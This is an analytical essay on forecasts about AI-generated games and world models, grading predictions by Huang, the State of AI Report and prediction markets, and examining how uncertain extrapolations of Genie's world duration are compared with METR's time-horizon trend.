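- If most games had to work this way, the forecast is unresolved and still looks ambitious, because conventional engines run nearly all of them.

"Largely the case" fits the third reading best. Huang had a reason to be optimistic because he sells the chips that would do the generating, but on the second reading his prediction was too cautious.

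The headline in Tom's Hardware turned his answer into a forecast of "fully AI-generated games", which is a different claim, since a game also needs rules and goals. The reporter, Jarred Walton, doubted that within ten years, or perhaps even twenty, anyone would be able to type a one-sentence request and instantly get an enjoyable game on their own PC. He noted that OpenAI used tens of thousands of GPUs for tools like Sora. Even if desktop chips doubled in performance every generation, a PC in 2034 would match only about 32 RTX 4090 gaming cards.

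Walton's forecast is unresolved, but the hardware argument now looks weak. Two world models from 2026 run in real time on a single RTX 5090, the next card in the series, because software improved much faster than chips. These models generate places to walk around in, which is still far from an enjoyable game. Walton also expected cloud computing to bring games generated on the fly much closer.

### Two predictions of a hit

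The State of AI Report, an annual review by the investor Nathan Benaich, makes about ten predictions for the following year, and its team grades them a year later. The 2024 edition predicted that a game based on interacting with generative AI would achieve "break-out status". The 2025 edition predicted that a real-time generative game would become the year's most-watched title on Twitch, the live-streaming site. The State of AI Report's *AI predictions for 2027* (2026) lists both as misses.

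The only explanation given for the first verdict was "Not yet." For the second, the team looked at Twitch's most-watched games between January 1 and September 1, 2026, which were League of Legends, Counter-Strike, GTA V, Valorant and World of Warcraft. Twitch (2026) reports that these five games drew nearly 1.7 billion hours of viewing combined. That is about 340 million hours per game, or an average of roughly 58,000 viewers per game at any moment over the eight months. The remaining four months are very unlikely to change the verdict.

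The second prediction was much harder to fulfil than the first, which had just failed. A game can be a great success without coming near the top of Twitch, and even modest success is rare. A trader in Manifold's *By the end of 2025 will there be a mostly AI generated* market cited a figure that 96% of games on Steam earn less than $1 million. In April 2025, trading in that market implied an 18% chance that a mostly AI-generated game would earn $1 million by the end of the year.

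Benaich has a financial interest in the subject, since *The State of AI Report 2026* (Benaich, 2026) names Odyssey, the start-up with the real-time video preview, among his investments. His team still graded both predictions as failures. It was more generous to a 2021 prediction that transformers would learn world models that let agents surpass humans in large and rich game environments. It graded this a hit because two systems "make progress in this direction". Under the team's current rules, a prediction that gets the direction right but fails a specific condition is only a partial success.

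The scorecard classes five of its graded predictions as media. The predictions that Hollywood would use generative effects and that an AI-generated song would chart came true, and the prediction of an acclaimed but controversial AI film was partly right. Both predictions about games missed. This is weak evidence, but it fits the difference between interactive worlds and clips, since a studio can select and edit clips.

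Across all subjects, the State of AI Report (2026) counts 33 hits, 13 partial successes and 23 misses among its predictions, and attributes the misses to "timing, more than direction." What it predicted about games may also have been wrong only in its timing, but nobody can tell until such a game succeeds. None of its nine predictions for 2027 is about games.

### What traders expected

A prediction market's price can be read as a probability, so a share priced at 25% means traders collectively give the event about a one-in-four chance. Most of the prices below come from Manifold.

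The markets differ in how much of a game the AI has to produce. CDBiddulph's series requires the AI to generate the graphics in real time. Manifold's *By 2029, will an AI be able to generate Video Games* instead requires one AI system that can turn any prompt, in any genre, into a game comparable to those of mid-budget studios in 2023. Accrue's *Manifold Creator*, a page that tracks one user's markets, also shows a version for indie games. Manifold's *By 2030, will a videogame that uses generative AI to create content* would resolve yes if one of Steam's ten most popular games had AI-written characters or plots. The market on a game from Elon Musk's xAI accepts almost any interactive software.

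| Event | Deadline | Price | Date of price | Source |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| AI-rendered game with a million downloads | 2026 | 25% | September 2024 | Manifold |
| The same | 2030 | 54% | September 2024 | Manifold |
| The same | 2038 | 79% | September 2024 | Manifold |
| AI-rendered games with a million paying users | 2026 | 34% | July 2025 | Manifold |
| The same | 2030 | 53% | July 2025 | Manifold |
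| AI can generate mid-budget games | 2029 | 35% | June 2026 | Accrue |
| AI can generate indie games | 2029 | 71% | June 2026 | Accrue |
| Game with generative content in Steam's top ten | 2030 | 82% | May 2026 | Manifold |
| xAI releases a video game | Before 2027 | 25% | June 2026 | Solflare |

Traders in the download markets gave a 75% chance that no such game would appear by 2026 and a 46% chance that none would appear by 2030. If none had appeared by 2026, the chance of four more years without one was therefore 46/75, or 61%, which works out to about a 12% chance of one appearing each year. The same calculation for 2030 to 2038 gives about 9% per year. So traders expected a roughly steady chance each year and didn't single out any year for a breakthrough.

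These forecasts may have been far too cautious. About a week after opening the first market, its creator wrote that the original Genie already met every criterion in Manifold's 2030 version except the million downloads, since it generated the required one frame per second. If the million users Oasis gained later that year count as downloads, the predicted event happened within months of the prices in the table.

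The Brier score, a standard measure of forecasting error, shows how much this matters:

(p − o)²

Here p is the forecast probability and o is 1 if the event happened and 0 if it didn't, so lower scores are better. A forecaster who always says 50% scores 0.25. The traders' price of 25% for 2026 scores 0.56 if Oasis counts and 0.06 if nothing does, which depends mostly on whether opening a web page counts as a download.

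One early trader in the same market cited a distillation technique that could produce 20 images per second and thought it would probably extend to video. The trader called the rest a very small step because "you just have to add controls". The trader was right about distillation, which had brought video close to real time by December 2024, but underestimated the difficulty of adding controls, as the work on latent actions and the failures of control in 2026 show.

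In Manifold's market on paying users, traders came to expect the milestone later but became more confident that it would happen. Between December 2024 and July 2025, the price for 2025 fell from 39% to 24%, while the price for 2030 rose from 46% to 53%. This was sensible, because the technology had improved but nobody had a hit with paying users. However, the December prices were inconsistent, at 39% for 2025 and only 36% for 2026. A game that reaches a million paying users by 2025 has also done so by 2026, so the second price should have been at least as high. With only 18 traders, nobody had corrected the mistake.

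In an even more thinly traded Manifold market, *When will Genie-like methods be used to train a frontier model*, traders bet on whether a leading AI model will learn to use computers by practising on generated screens, such as the claims software of an invented insurance company. In April 2026 the market stood at 39% for 2027 and 49% for 2029, but it had only two traders, so these prices are little more than two people's opinions.

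The mid-budget market stood at 33% in May 2025 and had hardly moved by June 2026, although Genie 3 appeared in between. This may not reflect expectations about world models, because an AI that writes a game's code would also satisfy the question. Axios' *The video game industry's new cheat code* (2026) describes playable demos that people built with language models, many resembling shooters such as Call of Duty. Matt Shumer, an AI investor who also builds games, told Axios that if something is "kind of possible today, in a year, it's going to be nailed". His prediction can be checked in August 2027. Even if he is right, a game built from code would run on rules and stored values, so it would not be evidence about frame-by-frame generation.

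The xAI market closes at the end of December. Its price in June was low for a question with such loose criteria. Traders apparently doubted that xAI would release anything that could be called a game, with or without generated graphics.

### What the doubters said

Julian Togelius, the games researcher who criticised Oasis, has also commented on Muse, Microsoft's name for the model earlier called WHAM. According to NYU Tandon's *Are AI-generated video games really on the horizon?*, he said that such simulations work well with massive training data but generally not far beyond what developers have recorded. Genie has since generated places that nobody ever filmed, but it learned from a much wider range of video, so a new alpine meadow may not be far beyond its data. The experiments by Kang and colleagues, in which errors rose sharply outside the training range, support Togelius. He gave no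 date or threshold, so his statement is more a claim about how these models work than a forecast.

The business objections don't depend on physics. One prediction was that "in a year or five" people would be playing custom adventures at home. In *Engine Failure* (2026), Joost van Dreunen, who runs a games-industry data company and teaches at New York University, calls this unlikely. He points out that Ubisoft employs 17,000 people and still struggles to make worlds that players like. He also thinks most people would rather have professionals make something for them, and compares generated worlds to the custom-designed shoes that companies once offered online with little success.

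His two deadlines are early 2027 and 2031, and he will almost certainly be right about the first. Some of his evidence was temporary, such as Project Genie's price of $250 per month and its restriction to the United States. His argument about demand is harder for developers to answer, because longer memory and better graphics don't make people want to design their own entertainment. But he doesn't consider that this argument might be wrong because players who dislike designing worlds could still enjoy ones that other players or studios have designed with a world model.

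van Dreunen quotes Togelius on cost as well. Togelius says that using a large language model for a game's dialogue costs several cents per conversation, which doesn't fit how games make money. Generating the picture is more expensive still. Odyssey's rate of $1 to $2 per hour would pay for dozens of such conversations.

Naavik, a games consultancy, cites an earlier forecast that failed. When ChatGPT appeared in 2022, many people in the industry believed that AI would transform game development within a year or two. Naavik says developers instead got thousands of small improvements, each raising productivity by about 10 to 15%. Several companies also sell tools that build complete games from prompts without using world models. People have made hundreds of games with these tools, but none has become a major hit.

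Naavik concludes that Genie is unlikely to produce the next breakout game on its own, and so far that is right. But the failure of other tools is only indirect evidence about world models, because a world model could attract people with something that isn't much like a game. Naavik suggests that generated worlds may find an audience as a separate medium, which people might share as they now share videos.

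### The share falls of January 2026

Project Genie opened to subscribers on January 29, 2026. The next day, investors sold shares in several companies that make or support games, including Unity, which sells a game engine; Roblox, which runs a platform where users build and play games; Take-Two, which publishes Grand Theft Auto; and AppLovin, which sells advertising for apps. Accounts of the falls in share prices differ.

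| Company | Fall stated by van Dreunen | Fall calculated from the share prices in his chart | Fall stated by Naavik |
|---|---|---|---|
| Unity | 24% | 24% | More than 20% |
| AppLovin | 17% | 14% | Not given |
| Roblox | 14% | 12% | More than 10% |
| Take-Two | 8% | 6% | More than 10% |

The figures probably start or end at different times. All of them show large falls, with Unity's the largest.

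The simplest explanation is that investors expected world models to replace game engines. That would explain why Unity, which depends most directly on selling an engine, fell the most. Naavik calls the reaction a "category error", because players want their actions to have predictable results, which an engine provides and Genie doesn't. A world in Project Genie lasted one minute at the time, so any investors who expected world models to replace engines must have had later versions in mind.

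AppLovin's fall is hard to reconcile with a careful assessment of Genie. Van Dreunen argues that if AI floods the market with games, their makers will need more help finding players, which is what AppLovin sells. This suggests that some investors were selling anything connected with games. Van Dreunen also thinks investors were trying to anticipate how AI would cut costs and consolidate the industry.

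The engine makers predicted that world models and game engines would be used together. Unity's chief executive, Matthew Bromberg, described generated video as an input that his company's tools would turn into a structured game. Tim Sweeney, the head of Epic Games, which makes the Unreal engine, expected the two approaches to leapfrog each other "until they come together for maximum effect". Both men had a commercial interest in this outcome because their companies sell engines, and Unity had just lost about a quarter of its market value. But Google's call for hybrid world models later that year is consistent with their prediction.

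It is difficult to extract a forecast from a share price. Suppose that Unity is worth V if game engines survive and nothing if they don't, and that investors put the chance of the second outcome at p. The price is then

(1 − p)V

and a 24% fall means that p rose from 0 to 0.24. But the price would also fall by 24% if investors were certain that engines would survive and earn 24% less. Neither interpretation says when the damage would occur. By December 2026 no widely played game was known to run on a world model, so a seller who expected engines to lose their customers within the year was too early. One who expected it by 2035 may still be right.

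### AMD buys World Labs

Eight months later, on September 28, *AMD acquires startup cofounded by ‘godmother of AI’ Fei-Fei Li* (Oreskovic, 2026) reported that AMD, Nvidia's rival in GPUs, was buying World Labs for $8.2 billion. *Why AMD is buying World Labs* (The Indian Express, 2026) reported that investors had valued the company at $1 billion in 2024, within months of its founding. Its value had risen about eightfold in two years.

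The price AMD is paying for World Labs is weaker evidence about interactive world models than it appears, because the company's main product, Marble, generates explicit 3D scenes, although it has also built RTFM. AMD is also buying people and knowledge more than a product. The analyst Patrick Moorhead, quoted in Financial Express' *‘Godmother of AI’ is now AMD’s chief scientist* (2026), called the deal a "talent and model-insight buy, not a revenue play". Li becomes AMD's chief scientist, and her team's experience will help AMD design chips for future models.

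Tom's Hardware reports that AMD had invested in World Labs in February and that part of the start-up's model already ran on AMD chips. AMD therefore knew more about what it was buying than most acquirers do. But it may be paying partly to keep an important partner away from competitors, including Nvidia, which had invested in the same round. AMD is paying entirely in shares, so if investors have overvalued AI companies in general, the real cost is lower than $8.2 billion. The companies expected to complete the deal by the end of the year, subject to approval by regulators.

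In Financial Express, Citigroup's Atif Malik listed three likely motives for AMD's purchase: more AI engineers, a better position in physical AI such as robotics, and more complete computing systems. None of these involves games, so the purchase can succeed even if no generated game ever becomes popular, and it isn't evidence against the doubts people expressed in January that one would.

### Sorting the forecasts

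The table includes a few forecasts from earlier sections. Those that depend on a disputed reading appear under the verdict for that reading.

| Verdict | Forecast | Position in December 2026 |
|---|---|---|
| Too early | AI transforms game development within a year or two (many in the industry, 2022) | Many small gains in productivity |
| Too early | Break-out game based on generative AI by 2025 (State of AI Report, 2024) | None by the deadline |
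| Too early | Generative game tops Twitch in 2026 (State of AI Report, 2025) | None in the top five by September |
| Too late | Every pixel generated in real time by 2029 to 2034, if one working system is enough (Huang, 2024) | Genie 3 did it in 2025 |
| Too late | Only a 25% chance of a million downloads by 2026, if Oasis counts (Manifold, 2024) | Oasis had a million users in 2024 |
| Unresolved | Every pixel generated in real time by 2029 to 2034, if most games must work this way (Huang, 2024) | Far from true |
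| Unresolved | No enjoyable game from a single prompt on a home PC before 2034 (Walton, 2024) | Right so far |
| Unresolved | xAI game before 2027 (Solflare, 25%) | The deadline is at the end of the month |
| Unresolved | AI-made mid-budget games by 2029 (Manifold, 35%) | Playable demos |
| Unresolved | Custom adventures at home unlikely within five years (van Dreunen, 2026) | Right so far |
| Unresolved | Engines that meet level L2 by 2029 to 2031 (Yu and colleagues, 2026) | Criteria may change |
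| Too vague | Larger video models lead to general simulators (OpenAI, 2024) | No threshold or date |
| Too vague | Engines and world models come together (Sweeney, 2026) | No threshold or date |
| Too vague | What is "kind of possible" is "nailed" in a year (Shumer, 2026) | "Nailed" has no definition |
| Too vague | Game companies lose value to world models (investors, January 2026) | No date |

In this small sample, working demonstrations came sooner than people expected and lasting success took longer. The forecasts that were too early required generative AI to change an industry or win a large audience. The forecasts that may have been too late were about what a system could do once, or how many people would try it. The evidence that demonstrations came sooner than expected is weaker, because both examples depend on a generous reading.

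Forecasters' financial interests were a poor guide to whether their predictions would be too optimistic or too cautious. Huang and Benaich both gain from enthusiasm about generated worlds, but Huang may have been too cautious, while Benaich's team was too optimistic twice.

None of the forecasts in the table gives a date by which a world will stay coherent for an hour or retain the details of a room for thirty minutes. People have mostly bet on hit games, which depend on taste and marketing as well as technology. Even if all those bets proved correct, they would tell us little about when the remaining technical problems will be solved.

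## Why the dates are hard to predict

One way to estimate when a generated world will stay coherent for an hour is to take the record of Google's Genie models and assume that duration doubles at a steady rate. If it grows from L₀ to L₁ in Δt months, the doubling time d is

d = Δt / log₂(L₁ / L₀)

and the duration t months after the second measurement is L₁ · 2^(t/d).

### Two trends, five years apart

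Genie 2's demonstrations typically lasted about 15 seconds in December 2024, and Genie 3's developers claimed "a few minutes" in August 2025. If a few minutes means three, duration grew twelvefold in eight months, doubling every 2.2 months. At that rate, it would have doubled another 6.6 times by the time Google announced Genie 4 almost fifteen months later, reaching almost five hours. Genie 4 offered a few minutes, so the extrapolation was too high by a factor of about a hundred.

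Press coverage of Genie 4 suggests a much slower trend. The Indian Express reported that its worlds stay consistent for two minutes, double the predecessor's limit. One doubling between August 2025 and October 2026 means a doubling time of about fifteen months.

An hour is 30 times as long as two minutes, which is 4.9 doublings. If each doubling takes 2.2 months, they take 11 months in total, and the first one-hour world arrives in autumn 2027. If each takes fifteen months, they take just over six years, and it arrives in late 2032.

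The two series measure different things. The first compares the usual length of Genie 2's published videos with a general claim about how long Genie 3 stays coherent. The second may describe memory, or it may compare Genie 4's coherence with Project Genie's former 60-second session limit.

Other pairs of figures are just as defensible. *Genie 2* (Parker-Holder, Ball and colleagues, 2024) reported that the model could keep a world consistent "for up to a minute", with most examples lasting 10 to 20 seconds. A forecaster could start from either figure. The table shows the results, always counting from two minutes in October 2026.

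| First figure | Second figure | Doubling time | One-hour world |
|---|---|---|---|
| 15 seconds (typical Genie 2 video) | 3 minutes (Genie 3) | 2.2 months | Autumn 2027 |
| 60 seconds (longest Genie 2 run) | 3 minutes (Genie 3) | 5 months | Late 2028 |
| 15 seconds (typical Genie 2 video) | 2 minutes (Genie 4) | 7.6 months | Late 2029 |
| 1 minute (Genie 3) | 2 minutes (Genie 4) | 15 months | Late 2032 |

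Even the two-minute figure is uncertain. NDTV's *Google DeepMind Unveils Genie 4* (2026) attributes "up to a few minutes" to TechCrunch and adds that some reports say two. Before subscribers got access, Google DeepMind's model page also gave a few minutes, but a day after the release Mynavi News reported that the page put continuous use at about one minute. If duration fell from three minutes with Genie 3 to one with Genie 4, extending that trend would have it halve every ten months and never reach an hour.

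Steady doubling is also an assumption, because two points fit any kind of curve. If the growth from 15 seconds to three minutes was linear instead, worlds last about 21 seconds longer each month and will reach an hour around the end of 2040.

### Few figures, chosen by developers

All of these calculations rest on two or three numbers that Google chose to publish or that journalists took from its announcements. Kowatek notes that Google described the first Genie in a detailed research paper but published none for Genie 2. According to Starling Lab, Google never released Genie 1 or Genie 2 to the public, so outsiders can't time these early models themselves.

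Small errors matter a lot in such a short series. If each figure in the fast trend could be too high or too low by up to a factor of two, the true growth from Genie 2 to Genie 3 could be anything from threefold to 48-fold, and the doubling time anything from 1.4 to 5 months. The slow trend is even less certain, because the same errors mean that growth from one minute to two could really be an eightfold increase or a fall by half.

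Exaggeration in developers' figures doesn't affect the trend if it stays constant. If Google always states twice the true duration, the factor of two appears in both L₁ and L₀ and cancels. But the exaggeration probably changed between Genie 2 and Genie 3. The figure of 15 seconds describes most of the Genie 2 examples, which came from a slow version of the model that nobody could play in real time, while the figure for Genie 3 is a claim about a real-time system.

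Other companies' models would provide more data, but they are hard to put in one series. Jack Parker-Holder, who placed the field where language models were in 2021, told heise online that many companies are building very different things under the name "world model" and that these are hardly possible to compare directly. Independent benchmarks such as WorldRoamBench avoid this problem by testing different models in the same way. So far they mostly show how models compared in 2026, and measuring how fast models improve will take repeated tests over several years.

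### What developers do with their gains

When a model gets faster, its developers can use the saved computation for a better picture, sound, or a longer history instead of for worlds that last longer.

Suppose, with invented numbers, that a model has 42 milliseconds for each frame and uses 30 to generate the picture and 12 to process its history. If engineers make everything twice as fast, the same work takes 21 milliseconds and leaves 21 free. Using all the free time for history would let the model process 4.5 times as much of it, assuming that the time needed rises in proportion. Using it all for the picture would give the picture 2.4 times as much computation and leave the memory unchanged. An outsider who tracked only memory would conclude that progress was rapid in the first case and had stopped in the second.

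Google's choices with Genie 4 look more like the second case, since it improved the picture and sound but still recommends Genie 3 for longer runs. Google also reports that early testers of Project Genie asked for deeper control over events and easier ways to build and share worlds. It doesn't mention any requests for longer sessions.

Film-makers may not need long sessions either, because a storyboard artist can do a lot with two minutes. According to Punto Informatico's *Genie 4 di Google porta suoni e fotorealismo nelle simulazioni*, some testers used Genie 4 to prototype films. Diego Rivas of Google DeepMind said that real-time generation matters most in tasks such as storyboarding, where people want to try ideas quickly. He also said repeatedly that it wasn't yet clear what the final product would be, which makes it hard to guess which property the company will improve next.

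Trade-offs arguably deserve little weight because they affect individual products more than the whole field. If Google stops pursuing longer worlds, a competitor that trains robots may pursue them instead, and a forecast about the best available system would still come true. Trade-offs also become less severe as computation gets cheaper. This is a good reason to forecast the longest world that any developer can produce at a stated minimum quality, rather than the length of the next Genie's worlds. Trade-offs still weaken the extrapolations above, which all follow a single company.

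Part of the limit on length is also unrelated to computation per frame. Drift depends heavily on how a model was trained, so a developer can't always make a world last longer by lowering picture quality.

### From announcement to release

Subscribers waited 177 days for Genie 3 after Google announced it, and 22 days for Genie 4. Google never released the first two Genies to the public, so forecasters can learn from only two delays, which differ by a factor of eight.

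The delay also affects how long worlds appear to last. In January 2026, subscribers got 60-second sessions with a model whose developers had claimed worlds lasting minutes. *I built marshmallow castles in Google’s new AI world generator* attributes the limit partly to a shortage of computing power. Shlomi Fruchter told the publication that Google set the limit "because we wanted to bring it to more users". He said each session has a chip to itself. With a 60-second limit, one chip can serve 60 people in an hour.

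Measuring progress by the session length available to subscribers therefore gives a different series. It starts at one minute in January 2026 and reaches three in November, when Google extended Genie 3's sessions. The doubling time is about six months, and at that rate the first one-hour session would come in early 2029. This trend reflects Google's willingness to pay for chips much more than it reflects drift.

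Release delays are the easiest of these problems to deal with. A question can specify whether it means a demonstration or a product, and even a six-month delay is small compared with the five years between the two extrapolations. Delays may also be getting shorter, as the 22 days suggest. However, Google released Genie 4 quickly with short sessions and only to eligible subscribers of its most expensive plan. Subscribers to the cheaper Pro plan had to join a waiting list. An hour-long world would occupy a chip for 60 times as long as a one-minute world, so a company could demonstrate it well before it could afford to offer it widely.

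### Milestones that need several things at once

A popular generated game needs more than a coherent world. Ma (2026), in BITKRAFT's *World Models*, an article from a venture capital firm that invests in games, lists four kinds of constraint:

- Technical: worlds have to last beyond a "one-to-two-minute drift wall", respond in under 50 milliseconds and run on cheap hardware.
- Architectural: many players have to be able to share one generated world.
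- Design: the world needs goals, feedback and other things that make a game out of a place to walk around in.
- Economic: a minute of generation has to cost less than players or advertisers will pay for a minute of attention.

Ma writes that all four have to be overcome together but are "not on the same timeline". Ma expects the kinds of game that only world models could provide to become feasible in roughly three to ten years.

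To see what this does to a forecast, suppose that each constraint has a 60% chance of being solved by 2031. If the four are independent, the chance that all of them are solved is

0.6⁴ ≈ 0.13

or 13%. At the other extreme, they might all depend on the same thing and succeed or fail together, which would make the joint chance 60%.

The truth probably lies between these. Imagine two equally likely futures, one in which research and investment go well and each constraint has a 90% chance, and one in which they go badly and each has a 30% chance. Each constraint still has a 60% chance overall, but the chance of solving all four is

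(0.9⁴ + 0.3⁴) / 2 ≈ 0.33

or 33%. Two forecasters who agree about every constraint can therefore disagree by a factor of more than four about the game, simply because they disagree about how the constraints are related.

Some of the constraints are clearly related. Faster chips and more efficient models reduce both latency and cost, and leave more computation for memory. Good game design depends on none of these. Trade-offs have the opposite effect, because a laboratory that uses its gains to improve the picture makes long sessions less likely. If the constraints conflict enough, the chance of meeting all of them could fall below 13%, and in the extreme case to zero.

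This kind of calculation can also make almost anything look improbable, because a forecaster who keeps adding requirements will always end up with a small number, even when some of the requirements turn out to be unnecessary. Ma, for example, includes multiplayer among the four constraints, but in the same article calls it a "category error" to treat multiplayer as the test of whether the technology has arrived. Without multiplayer, the probability is 0.6³, or 22%, instead of 13%, if the constraints are treated as independent.

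Developers can also build products that avoid a constraint they can't meet. Ma expects world models to prove their value to consumers in video-making before games, and thinks a credible product that turns wedding or holiday photos into a walkable 3D scene is likely within 24 months. That product wouldn't need other players or a scoring system. It would be a success for AI-generated worlds, but it wouldn't fulfill a forecast about games. If it stored the scene as Gaussian splats, as Ma suggests, it wouldn't be an interactive world model either.

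### Other routes to the same product

A milestone can also fail to arrive because people stop needing it. Ordinary games already do much of what is difficult for world models. PC Gamer's *Google DeepMind's new AI is nearly here* (2025) pointed out in response to Genie 3 that developers have spent decades making games that remember more than a minute of play, and that these games will probably be cheaper too.

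Ordinary games can't yet be generated on request, but AI that writes code may make this possible. Naavik's *World Models* (2025), written with the venture capital firm Lightspeed, argues that AI could automate existing game production, including the code, the 3D objects and their textures. The games would run in a normal engine, and Naavik and Lightspeed think this approach could beat world models "at least in many cases".

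They also describe a compromise in which a conventional engine tracks where everything is in a plain "grey box" version of the world, and a video model paints over it. Ma argues that a studio that owns a simulator already has the positions, speeds and inventories in its game as exact numbers, so predicting the next state from those numbers is faster and more accurate than working it out from pixels. Ma cites Roblox, which announced a hybrid of engine and video model in April 2026.

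Founder Collective's *Gaming Stocks Tanked After Project Genie. Here’s Why the Market Overreacted* likewise predicts that engines such as Unity and Unreal will absorb the technology. All three investors could profit from companies that follow these routes, and Lightspeed names several AI companies it has backed. But Google also expects to build hybrids. According to Punto Informatico, Gemini would write code and text, and Genie would turn them into a simulation.

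A forecaster can include this risk with one extra term. If r is the chance that rival routes permanently remove the reason to build something, and F(T) is the chance that it would otherwise exist by date T, then

P(by T) = (1 − r) · F(T)

If r, the chance that the milestone is never reached, is 30%, then the probability of reaching it by a given date can't rise above 70%, however distant the date. Extrapolating a trend always gives some date, so it leaves out the chance that the milestone is never reached.

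There are good reasons to keep r low for the technical milestones. Games aren't the only source of demand, and Ma estimates that investors put more than $10 billion into world-model companies in 18 months, mostly for robotics and other industrial uses. Ma contrasts world models with virtual reality, which was of little use until it had an audience at home, and concludes that world models can pay for themselves without a successful game. A robot developer who wants to simulate a cluttered kitchen may also find that neither people nor AI can write rules for everything in it. r should be higher for the milestone about a game that people keep playing, since players don't care how a game generates its pictures.

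The hybrids make the wording of a forecasting question more important, because a popular grey-box game wouldn't count under the milestones proposed earlier but could settle a question with looser rules.

### What a better trend looks like

Progress in writing software has a much better record than progress in generating worlds. METR, a research organisation that evaluates AI systems, measures it with the "time horizon", which *Measuring AI Ability to Complete Long Software Tasks* (2025) introduced. METR collects programming and research tasks and times skilled people on most of them. It then runs each AI model on the same tasks and fits a curve of the form

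P(success) = 1 / (1 + (t / h)^β)

Here t is the time a task takes a person, and β describes how quickly success falls as tasks get longer. The formula gives one half when t equals h, so h is the task length at which the model succeeds half the time. The original paper found that h had doubled about every seven months since 2019.

The hours in this measure describe how difficult a task is. An AI model with a two-hour horizon may finish a two-hour task in a few minutes. Genie's minutes are the actual time a world lasts, so forecasters can't use METR's doubling time to predict how long worlds will last.

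METR's method still shows what the Genie record lacks. Every AI model attempts tasks from the same collection, and the tasks have known human completion times. The definition also includes a success rate, so a single lucky run doesn't count. METR built much of its history retroactively, by testing models from 2019 onward for a paper that appeared in 2025. It had enough models to compare different curves, and METR's *Task-Completion Time Horizons of Frontier AI Models* explains that steady doubling fitted the data much better than a straight line or a hyperbola.

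The length of the series also makes its doubling time less sensitive to errors in the starting figure. METR's *Time horizon limitations* (2026) notes that it hardly matters whether GPT-2, a language model from 2019, had a horizon of half a second or three seconds. From GPT-2 to Claude Opus 4.5, which had a horizon of about 4 hours and 49 minutes in late 2025, the doubling time is 5.4 months with the first figure and 6.5 months with the second, so a sixfold difference at the start changes the result by a fifth. In the Genie series, starting from 60 seconds instead of 15 makes the doubling time more than twice as long.

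Even this trend has large uncertainties. METR's 95% confidence interval for Claude Opus 4.5's time horizon ran from 1 hour 49 minutes to 20 hours 25 minutes. At one doubling every seven months, it would take about two years to get from the lower figure to the higher one. A LessWrong post, *How to game the METR plot*, criticizes METR for having only 14 tasks in the range of one to four hours, where the leading models of 2025 were. METR's *Time Horizon 1.1* (2026) describes an enlarged set of 228 tasks, but only 31 of them take a person eight hours or longer.

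The best models have since become too capable for that set as well. Since May 2026, METR has warned that its measurements above 16 hours are unreliable. If a model solves nearly all the long tasks, the test can't show whether its horizon is 20 hours or 200. Errors in the task times add to the uncertainty near this limit. METR's *Impact of modelling assumptions on time horizon results* (2026) estimates that correcting them might lower the leading models' horizons by about 30%, though the reduction could be anywhere from zero to 60%.

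Good measurements also don't show whether a trend will continue. METR discusses a forecasting model in which one parameter controls how much the growth in time horizons speeds up. Changing that parameter alone moves the arrival of an AI that can automate coding from 2028 to 2050, and the existing data do little to narrow down its value. Since six years of comparable measurements still leave this much uncertainty, a range of 2027 to 2032 for the one-hour world is probably too narrow.

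Benchmarks for generated worlds have a much lower ceiling than METR's. Most use runs of a minute or less, so a model that stays coherent for two minutes would score the same as one that stays coherent for two hours.

### What can be forecast better

Speed on given hardware is better suited to extrapolation because anyone with the same GPU can repeat the measurement without having to define "coherent". In the Apple team's tests, response time halved about every five and a half months. If each future halving takes between five and a half months and a year, response time will fall tenfold sometime between mid-2028 and spring 2030. That range is less than two years, compared with five for the one-hour world.

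The cost of each frame should soon be almost as easy to follow. Since November 2026, developers have been able to rent Genie 4 at published prices, and Google specifies that they get a continuous stream at 720p and 24 frames per second. There is no public series of these prices yet, but recording the price of an hour of the stream every few months would produce one. Clip generators already have a public price series. The Decoder's *Google Veo 3 adds 1080p 9:16 video and drops prices by half* (2025) reported one large cut, and Google's *The latest AI news we announced in November 2026* (2026) announced another, of 30%, for Gemini Omni 1.2 Flash.

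Prices are less reliable than timings, since a company can sell below cost to attract customers or keep prices high when it has no competition. Together, prices and timings can show when an hour of use would be affordable, which sets an earliest date for a mass-market product, but they don't show when a world will stay coherent for an hour.

Google could make duration easier to forecast without running a new test, by stating whether Genie 4's two minutes refer to coherence or to memory. The fifteen-month doubling time is a reasonable first estimate only if the two minutes refer to memory, and even then it applies only to memory.

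The most useful new measurement would be a version of METR's time-horizon curve for generated worlds. Testers would fix a set of prompts and routes and run each model for lengths that double from 30 seconds to 64 minutes. At each length, judges would record how often the world is still coherent and how often a place is still correct when the user returns to it. The model's horizon would be the length at which half the runs succeed. Repeating the test every year with the same prompts would show how fast the horizon is growing, and retesting a few unchanged open models would show whether the judges' standards had shifted.

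In such a test, 20 runs at each of the eight lengths would produce 42.5 hours of video per model, which would cost less than $100 to generate at Odyssey's 2025 rates. Judges could watch it all in about a week. Getting access would be harder, because Project Genie stops after three minutes at most, and only Google can let testers continue to the full 64 minutes.
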